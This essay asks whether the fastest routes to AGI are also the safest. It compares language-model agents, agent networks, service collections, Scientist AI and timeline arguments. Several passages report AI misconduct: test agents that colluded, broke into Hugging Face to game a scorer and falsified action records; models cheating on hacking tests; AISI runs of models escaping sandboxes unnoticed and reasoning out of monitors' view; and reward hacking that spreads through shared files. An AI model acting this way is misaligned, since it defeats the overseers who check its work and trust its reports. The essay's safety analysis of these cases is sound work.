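To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It multiplies four probabilities, each assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened, to get about 10% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). They then worked through two examples of how language model agents might change the result.

| Step | Carlsmith | Larger cuts | Smaller cuts |
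|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs similarly | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Overall risk** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

They wrote that language model agents should lower the risk by about a factor of ten, but neither example gives that result. The example with larger cuts lowers the risk by a factor of 200, and the one with smaller cuts lowers it by a factor of about five. The results differ mostly because "very substantially" means dividing by ten in the first example and by two in the second.

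The revised figures also take account of how likely developers are to use this design at all. Suppose that AGI takes the form they describe with probability c, in which case the risk is r, and that any other AGI carries Carlsmith's 10%. The overall risk is

cr + 0.1(1 − c).

Even if r is zero, c must be at least 90% for a tenfold cut, 81% for the 1.9% figure, and 99.5% for the 0.05% figure. It is hard to see how anyone in 2023 could have been that sure of the way developers would build AGI.

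The individual cuts are uneven too. Lowering the first 0.4 assumes that goals in English replace numerical rewards, but they do so only inside the agent. The developer has already used numerical rewards to train the model that the agent calls, and the agent inherits the model's habits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention models that learned from RLHF to flatter their users. They also describe an agent that held its arm between a ball and the camera so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the ball.

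Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested how well agents keep to written rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models hacking exercises with set limits and ran each model 475 times. All five cheated, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). When asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. This is still much better than a boat-racing agent that never finishes the race, so goals in plain language do seem to help. But the results contradict Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that such goals "effectively" eliminate worries about misspecified reward.

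The argument for lowering the second probability is that fewer inputs would lead an agent to seek power. But the risk depends on whether any system ever receives such an input. A company that handles 100 million requests will almost certainly receive one, even if the rate falls from one in a million to one in ten million.

The reduction in the chance of permanent disempowerment depends on people, or a weaker AI working for them, reading the agents' plans and disabling any agents that are seeking power. This works only if the written plans are the real ones and somebody acts in time. A model that had picked up a different goal in training could undo both of the large reductions at once, because it would not be pursuing the goal in the file, and the plans in the file might not reveal its real goal. Multiplying the two reductions as if they were independent therefore exaggerates the benefit.

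Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this worry less pressing than it seems. They argued that nobody tells the model its answers are steering an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. They also argued that running the agent doesn't change the model, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the memory file, where people could read it. This fairly described many agents in 2023, which were chat models with a program around them, but it doesn't fit a model trained to work as an agent.

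### Should developers speed agents up?

Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that speeding up language model agents was neutral or perhaps good for safety. He was explaining why the team that later became METR, which evaluates AI models, should publish more of what it learned about AI models. In his view, fears of an AI takeover come mainly from scaling up systems that developers train as a single black box to get results. An agent like AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, instead takes one step at a time, each of which a person would rate highly. Better agents also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their trainers.

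As with RLHF, Christiano worried about an overhang, which could build up if companies spent billions on larger models and neglected agents. He guessed that bringing progress forward by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, once developers had used up the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much by then. If both guesses are right, the gain and loss in safety work cancel out, so the case for speeding up agents depends on whether they are a safer kind of AI. Christiano tentatively thought the overall effect was positive, but he was hesitant about speeding agents up on purpose.

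Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for about twenty years, reached a similar view through different reasoning. He expected developers to add what language models lacked, such as long-term memory, tools and the ability to check their own progress. Each addition would make the others more useful, and small firms and individuals could afford the experiments. AGI might arrive sooner as a result, which he considered a drawback. But people could give the system several goals in English, including staying under human control, and remind it of them as often as necessary.

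Herd liked the approach most for its low safety tax. Developers have to keep an agent on task to make it useful, and much the same work would keep it to its ethical goals. He didn't regard this as a complete solution, because the record of an agent's thinking would quickly become too long for anyone to read, and the approach did little to ensure that the agent's goals stayed the same over time.

A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, argued for speeding up deep learning as a whole. The contributor expected computers to eventually become powerful enough for someone to evolve an AI by simulated natural selection, and thought nobody would be able to understand or control the result. The contributor considered neural networks easier to study, correct and switch off, and so wanted people to improve them as fast as possible and use them to solve alignment first. This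 argument depends on evolved AI being a serious competitor, but the contributor gave no evidence that it was close. A reader suggested freezing hardware development, which would also hold back simulated evolution. The contributor's plan excluded new general-purpose chips, but profits from deep learning help pay for better chips.

### The turn to end-to-end training

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that developers would not keep building agents out of readable parts. He thought the fastest way to a capable agent was end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains the model on whole tasks in complicated environments. He also considered this one of the worst ways to develop AI if people wanted to align it. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would improve agents' abilities only marginally at most, probably less than RLHF had.

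Habryka was right about where the field was going. DeepSeek's big advance in reasoning came from rewarding correct answers, and training on results is now a standard part of building reasoning models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had foreseen that developers might turn to reinforcement learning if language model agents fell behind, and had urged the field to invest in those agents instead. Developers ended up combining the two approaches, producing systems that take instructions in English and whose habits come partly from numerical rewards.

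Christiano had also written that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. That now looks too optimistic, though it depends on what counts as human-level. He more accurately predicted that models trained end to end would keep reasoning in steps that people could at least superficially follow. Habryka expected such training to produce nothing easy to audit, but for a time, at least, reasoning models were easier to audit in one important respect than earlier models.

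### Why readable reasoning helped

In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each new piece of text passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can influence the bottom only after the model has written it down and read it back. So a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before has to pass through the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought.

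*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues at AI companies and research groups, says that prompting a model to think out loud improves its performance and leads it to do more of its reasoning in words that people can read. This is a clear case of speed and safety coinciding, because a monitor, usually another AI system, can then search the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

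Training on outcomes had an advantage for monitoring a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary chat model thinks out loud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model is under less of this pressure if the developer scores only the final answer, though scoring each step for how it looks can bring the pressure back. But scoring only the answer also creates no incentive for the reasoning to be complete or easy to follow. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

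### The attack on Hugging Face

Readable reasoning proved useful in July 2026, after AI agents had already caused a serious security breach. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get the automated scorer to pass them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

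Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some risked their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Some also tried to falsify the record of their actions for the scorer, although they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

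This is the same failure as the boat in the lagoon, on a much larger scale. The agents were given their tasks in plain language and understood the purpose, but many of them worked to pass the scorer instead. A developer can't fix that by wording the goal more clearly.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their published account. They worked out what the agents were trying to do largely because the agents had written it down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's much lower estimate of the chance of disempowerment assumes that someone reads such plans and steps in. In this case, the attack went on for days, and the most careful reading came weeks afterwards.

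OpenAI published its own report in August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. Others called for AI development to slow down. The Decoder reported that METR asked for independent investigations of such incidents, including into whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had encouraged the behaviour. The answer would be important to the argument about language model agents because it would show how far the training that made them capable also led them to cheat.

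### Reasoning that nobody can read

Monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes less useful if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or if it can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined both abilities. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to network design had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues described both abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expected monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

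The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled than the rest. An earlier study with OpenAI, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, asked models to solve problems under restrictions, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 2.7% of its chains of thought and 61.9% of its final answers. Larger models had more control, but more reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI judged the ability unlikely to pose a major risk at that point. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise argues that rewarding checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. The results probably depend on what developers reward and which data they use. Habryka's objection is too simple if it means that training on outcomes always hides a model's reasoning.

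The link with better text prediction is more troubling because better prediction is a large part of what has made language models more capable, so developers can't easily give it up. In 2023, writing out the steps made models both more capable and easier to read. But as the underlying models improve, they need to write down less to solve a problem of a given difficulty.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of new models show a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected in May. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition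 student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total. These figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, monitoring a model's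 actions is also getting harder, and developers will have to depend on it more if they can no longer rely on reading the model's reasoning.

Astra's design shows how commercial pressure can work against readability. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", in which information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text. This saves computing power at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models, but it also leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected customers to favour systems they could understand. Customers may well do so when other things are equal, but they also care about price.

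Researchers disagree about how much difference the design made. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that Astra can do little more unwritten reasoning in sequence than GPT-4 could. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model also does more of its reasoning without writing it down. If he is right, banning recurrent depth would only slow the loss of readability, because developers would still make their models larger.

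### An advantage of one stage

OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. It also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to, which makes them harder to supervise. Because the rate of violations counts only those that somebody detects, a developer looking at that rate alone would see speed and safety improving together even if some violations went undetected.

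Leike's original contrast has held up. Language models still start out knowing far more about people than an agent trained only on games, and they still take instructions in plain English. Both advantages are inherent to language models and make it easier to tell a system what to do. Language models also make it easier to check what a system is doing, but this advantage was greatest when they had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and it shrinks as they get better at reasoning without writing it out. Leike himself is cautious, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

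So the quickest route was also the easiest to supervise mainly during one stage in the development of language models. In 2023, developers got readable reasoning as a by-product of getting better answers. OpenAI now calls preserving it a core goal of its research, and a company that turns down a cheaper design to keep its models' reasoning readable incurs a safety tax.

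## Do other designs promise both speed and safety?

Developers could worry less about losing a model's readable reasoning if the system around the model showed people what they needed to know. Craig Kaplan's network of people and AI agents is meant to do this, and he was already calling it the fastest and safest path to AGI in *Surviving AI, Episode 13 Short* (2023). Proponents of several other designs make similar claims, while some safety researchers prefer designs they expect to take longer.

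### A network of people and AI agents

When Kaplan was a graduate student in the 1980s, many AI programs still followed rules that people had written by hand. Anyone could look up the rule behind an answer, but nobody managed to write enough rules to match the knowledge of a five-year-old. Neural networks learn for themselves, but people can't read what they have learned. Kaplan wants the advantages of both. The agents in his network can be ordinary, opaque language models, but they solve problems together through a shared symbolic structure of explicit steps and rules. People can inspect what each agent does and the messages it sends to the others. They also teach the agents and vote on the system's ethics.

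He expects the network to be fast because its parts already exist. In 2024, he contrasted it with spending billions and waiting 2 to 10 years for a much more powerful single model. A developer could connect today's models straight away and add stronger ones as they appeared. In his white paper, he says safe superintelligence is possible "today" by this method.

Kaplan argues for safety by analogy with human society. In the podcast interview *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, he pointed out that he and his host couldn't read each other's minds, yet neither feared that the other would kill everyone. People can see what others do and have rules about it. He thinks agents could watch one another in the same way, even if they came to think thousands of times faster than people. By contrast, he compares RLHF to Whack-a-Mole, because users keep finding new ways to get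 the answers that developers have trained a model not to give. He admits that the network's values could still change as it develops.

His main evidence is a business he ran for 14 years, which collected stock forecasts from millions of ordinary investors. The combined forecasts guided a hedge fund that ranked in the top 10 in 2018. This suggests that a crowd of amateurs can compete with professionals, at least in a good year. But the forecasters were people, and the market scored every forecast. Much of the work AGI would have to do, such as running a company, doesn't divide into small predictions that somebody can average and check.

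Averaging also works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose that n forecasters are right on average, that each forecast has error variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the averaged forecast is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are unrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the variance by 99%. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5, it cuts the variance by just under half, and adding a million more forecasts would hardly help. A network of agents that all run on the same few language models is likely to have correlated errors. This would affect safety too, because an agent is a poor check on another agent that shares its blind spots.

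*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a better argument for the speed of networks. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, then write up the results itself. Firms have a reason to work this way because the best models are expensive and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common standards for communication between agents also make it easier.

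However, this patchwork could grow without anyone planning it, as firms connect their agents for their own purposes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise it as AGI straight away. Kaplan's safety argument applies only to a network with his rules, records and votes. These take time to set up, so if networks are the fastest route to AGI, the fastest network may well be one without them.

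### What agents learn from watching one another

Kaplan says that individual agents can remain black boxes as long as people can see and audit what they do together. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested how agents behave when they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code aimed at it.

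Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

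Kaplan would presumably want better checks than a flawed automatic test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and caught all but one of 172 cheats. The next agent still saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated anyway. When the system had accepted a cheat, 96% of agents copied it. With a note that an audit had later reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still did.

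Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted by the system. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison may overstate the effect of a cheating neighbour, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. The shared-file experiments don't have this weakness, because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat.

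Honest agents reduced cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12% of the agents in the networks were cheating, compared with 30% when the honest agents kept quiet. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. This is good evidence for Kaplan's idea that agents can keep one another in check. But the warning has to come early. In teams where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% where the cheat had no label.

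The choice of model made an even larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This may not hold in every setting, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. The shared file was equally open to both models, so its openness can't explain why one cheated nearly every time and the other never did. Developers would still have to align the agents themselves, the hard problem Kaplan hoped to avoid by putting safety into the network.

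These experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. If a reviewer catches nearly all the copied cheats before anyone uses the code, the main harm is wasted work. But if the agents are moving money or breaking into a server, catching the cheats afterwards may be too late. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators hadn't anticipated.

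A safer network would therefore let people see everything but limit what the agents can see. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and wants researchers to test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file stops the cheats from spreading. Tomašev and colleagues would keep monitoring details secret from the agents so that they can't learn to stay just below the level that sets off an alarm. But agents work quickly together because they can build on each other's results immediately, so every check that must come first slows them down.

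### Harm that no single agent causes

Even a complete record of what honest agents did might not reveal a danger. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", in which harm results from many small decisions and nobody can say which agent was responsible. They also cite research showing that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. An auditor would find only ordinary price changes in the record.

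The size of the record is another difficulty. If a million agents each took ten important actions a day, and one person could properly review 500 a day, the network would need 20,000 reviewers. Other AI systems could do most of the reviewing, as Kaplan proposes, but people would then rely on the judgement of systems they can't read. Tomašev and colleagues think a capable network might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

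Tomašev and colleagues also expect safer agents to be at a disadvantage if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Customers who can't tell which agents are safe will choose the cheap ones, so a network has a safety tax too. They suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, limits on what agents can reach outside the network, and automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or stop agents' activity when something looks wrong. Many of these measures are still at an early stage. Even so, they think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because writing rules for transactions is easier than correcting the goals of an opaque mind.

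That advantage depends on no single agent becoming too powerful for the rest to restrain. Kaplan says that developers can add very powerful models to his network as they appear, and that the network will always be more capable than any of its parts. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the network is safe, because the other members have to be able to restrain the strongest one without its help. If one model does most of the difficult thinking, the others may be unable to check it, and the network becomes a single opaque AI with many assistants.

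### AI that nobody owns

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, wants a network with no central owner. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* describes Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks, logical reasoning about probabilities, and an evolutionary method that writes, tests and improves programs. All three draw on a common store of knowledge. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, would coordinate the system across computers around the world.

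He thinks his team may soon overtake large language models in some important practical uses. Hyperon can run on ordinary computers, so the team wouldn't have to wait for giant data centres. But he doesn't claim that speed itself makes AGI safer. He criticises Anthropic for treating the choice between going fast and slowing down as the main question, and says the answer depends on seven conditions, or "hinges". They include whether AGI needs enormous computers, whether people can see what it is doing, whether someone can copy it and run it alone, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

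Goertzel expects his design to do well on most of these. People could read the system's chains of inference and the programs it evolves. Someone who stole the code would have only a snapshot and would keep falling further behind, because they would lack the shared knowledge and the other agents that keep improving the network. A system with many participants would also be less likely to serve the interests of one company or government.

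Reading individual steps may not be enough to understand a large system, though, especially since part of Hyperon consists of neural networks. Goertzel points out a more serious weakness. A group with a copy only a tenth as capable as the main network might still be able to design a pathogen that kills most of humanity, and once it could do that, it would not need to keep up with the network. He also accepts that a state might rebuild the network's advantages and that rich participants might take over the network's government.

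Goertzel's design would also make AGI harder to stop. He argues that a pause in AI development is unenforceable if AGI can run on scattered, ordinary machines, and that people should therefore choose the safest decentralised design. Yet he expects Hyperon itself, if it succeeds, to free AGI from giant data centres. If AGI would otherwise need them, his project would remove the means of control whose absence he cites as a reason to pursue it. His claim to be on a fast route is mainly a forecast for now, since he offers working infrastructure and some agents that revise their own code as evidence, but no comparison with the leading models.

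### Services instead of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs to build a general agent. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a particular kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. One service develops new services. The collection could eventually do anything people wanted, at a superhuman level, without containing any system that pursues its own goals across the whole world.

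Drexler also thought that the most direct way to make AI improve itself was to automate the separate tasks of AI research, and that an agent able to rewrite itself would add little. In his view, people could guide and monitor the work from outside the research loop without slowing it down. He distinguished basic research, which could safely go very fast, from products that act on the world and need more care. If he is right, speed and safety conflict much less during research than at release.

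The safety argument is that a narrow task limits what a system has reason to do. A translation system can know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Developers can also have several systems check one another, and Drexler expected collusion between them to be fragile and easy to disrupt. The effect of warnings in Vaid's experiments partly supports him. But the cheating in those experiments didn't require collusion. The agents copied what they saw, without any agreement or secrecy.

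Drexler was partly right about how AI would develop. Goertzel says that each generation of coding agents already helps build the next, which is close to the automated research Drexler had in mind. But the companies doing this mostly use general models that can also write a poem or plan a holiday. They also sell general agents because customers want them, although Drexler had argued that such agents offered no compelling value. He also warned that his own approach brought "ample risks", since advanced services could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous general agent. He said researchers needed to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

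### Designs that accept a delay

Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes compulsory limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can control "tool AI", which is very strong in only one or two of these, but could not control a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. A program that only plays Go, even at a superhuman level, would not take over a government, for instance. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and enforce the caps through the few companies that make the specialised chips.

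Aguirre wants to postpone AGI until people understand it well enough to decide together whether to build it, and he doesn't claim that tools are a faster way to get there. He expects tools to provide most of the benefits in medicine and science in the meantime. His plan and Goertzel's can't both succeed, because Hyperon is supposed to run on scattered hardware, which would be the hardest kind to cap. Aguirre also suggests combining tools into larger systems under human oversight. If Tomašev and colleagues are right about patchwork AGI, such a combination could acquire all three properties even though no single tool has all three, so regulators would have to watch the connections between tools as well as the tools themselves.

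In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed another kind of AI without goals. His "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would produce theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely each is to be true, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Neither would take actions in the world. Bengio expects this to be safer because a system that only explains and predicts has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. He suggests using it to speed up scientific research, including AI safety research, but he mainly argues that it is a safer path than building agents, and his argument doesn't depend on its being the fastest.

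Scientist AI could also supervise agents built by others. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was above some limit ε. If the agents take N actions a year and the estimates are accurate, the expected number of serious harms is at most Nε a year. The limit has to fall as people use more agents to keep this bound from rising, and a lower limit would also block useful actions more often.

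The 2025 proposal rested mostly on theory, and customers could easily turn the system into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answer, as programs already do with language models. Bengio's design may remove the system's own incentives to misbehave, but the developer would still have to stop customers from using it this way.

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail, map its cells and connections, and run a working model of it on a computer. The model should have roughly the same values as the person whose brain was scanned, so developers wouldn't need to specify human values from scratch. But whole brain emulation is a long way off. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which is still not a working model. The fly's brain has about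 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about what would happen if this research only partly succeeded. Researchers might learn enough about how the brain works to build a brain-like AI long before they could copy a whole person. The AI could have something like a human ability to learn without the instincts and upbringing that make most people care about others. Some researchers would welcome it as a fast route to AGI because they expect language models to stall before they can do original science or run a company. But nobody has shown how to give such a system safe goals, and Bostrom thought it might be especially dangerous.

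An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a full emulation carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, ordinary AI 15% and a half-understood brain-like AI 30%. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability p and otherwise produces the brain-like AI, it is safer than ordinary AI only if

5p + 30(1 − p) < 15,

which means that p must be above 60%. Even a successful emulation might only postpone the risk from ordinary AI, since somebody could still build that afterwards. A developer in a hurry would also have every reason to stop at the brain-like AI, which arrives first.

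The advocates of these designs differ at least as much over speed as over safety:

| Design | Speed claim | Safety claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of people and AI agents | Fastest, because it uses existing models | People and agents can see and check every action | A hedge fund guided by human forecasts; in experiments, cheating spread through shared records, though early warnings helped |
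| Decentralised, partly symbolic AI | May soon beat language models at some tasks, without giant data centres | Readable reasoning, no single owner, and copies that fall behind | Working infrastructure, but no comparison with leading models |
| Collection of AI services | Automating research tasks is the most direct way to improve AI | Narrow tasks and systems that check one another | AI does help to build AI, but mostly in the form of general agents |
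| Tool AI | Accepts a delay to AGI | No system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Strong narrow systems exist; combinations of tools could bring the danger back |
| Scientist AI | Faster science, with no need to reach AGI first | A system that only explains and predicts has no goals to pursue | Mostly theory; users could turn it into an agent |
| Brain emulation | Accepts a long delay | Keeps the values of a known person | A map of a fly's brain; partial success could produce a less safe, brain-like AI |

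## Would starting sooner leave more time when it matters most?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman considered whether AGI would come soon or in the distant future, and whether the takeoff that followed would be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected developers to coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. He also expected a slower takeoff in that case, because less unused computing power would have built up. He thought a slower takeoff would give people more time to make AI safe by experiment and to adapt to it.

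People who want more time to prepare don't usually ask for an earlier deadline. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state Altman's reasoning so that he would recognise it as his own. Neither worked at OpenAI or was fully convinced. They divided the case into four premises:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps.
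2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through a short timeline and a slow takeoff safely.

### Waiting would be better if the takeoff stayed slow

Hadshar and Lintz concede that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. People would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Some invented figures show how much less likely it has to be:

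| Path | Years before takeoff | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and slow | 3 | 4 |
| Soon and fast | 3 | 1 |
| Late and slow | 10 | 4 |
| Late and fast | 10 | 1 |

A late, slow takeoff is better than an early, slow one if the seven extra years before takeoff have any value. An early, slow takeoff is better than a late, fast one only if three more years of takeoff are worth more than seven more years before it, so a year of takeoff must be worth more than about 2.3 years before takeoff.

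But developers can't pick a row. At most they can influence whether AGI comes soon or late, and a fast takeoff could happen in either case. Suppose the chance of a slow takeoff is p if AGI comes soon and q if it comes late. Hurrying then adds 3(p − q) years of takeoff on average but gives up seven earlier years. If p is 70% and q is 50%, the gain is about seven months, so hurrying is justified only if a year of takeoff is worth nearly 12 earlier years. A small effect on the speed of takeoff is not enough to support Altman's conclusion.

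### Why slow, and why soon?

The claim that a slow takeoff is safer is the least controversial of the four. A sudden jump in capability could overwhelm existing safeguards and give governments little chance to respond. Developers also hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which should work better if the generations aren't far apart in capability. The main drawback is that a slow takeoff gives more companies and states time to acquire powerful models. Hadshar and Lintz think a short timeline would partly offset this, because fewer would be close to the frontier when the takeoff began.

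The safety benefit of a slow takeoff also depends on which part is slow. OpenAI expected that even a transition that began slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Most of the extra time would then come while AI was still fairly weak, and people would have much less time with the systems that worried them most.

The link between an early start and a slow takeoff depends partly on coordination. In 2023, only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western, and most acknowledged the risks of AI. Training a leading model took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Hadshar and Lintz thought all this might change with time, though they added in a footnote that later companies might be more cautious if people came to understand the risks better.

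Later events give the footnote some support. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A few weeks later, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to a slowdown proposal from Anthropic's chief executive. Industry support for slowing down seems to have grown as AI became more capable, which makes it doubtful that coordination is easiest early on. Still, supporting a slowdown in general is much easier than agreeing on its terms.

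### How a halt can lead to a jump

Altman's other reason for expecting a slower takeoff was a smaller overhang. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows fourfold a year, and governments ban larger training runs for two years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as the last one.

Without the ban, developers would have reached the same sixteenfold level at the same time, but they would have passed through a fourfold level a year earlier. Skipping that step is dangerous because people lose the chance to find the fourfold model's faults and prepare for something stronger. Researchers could also make the jump larger by using small models to find better algorithms during the ban.

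A government that could enforce the ban could also control how it ended. It might let each new training run use at most twice the computing power of the last, so developers would need four steps to reach the sixteenfold level. It could also limit chip production during the ban. One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers thought this would be easier than restricting software, because making chips depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

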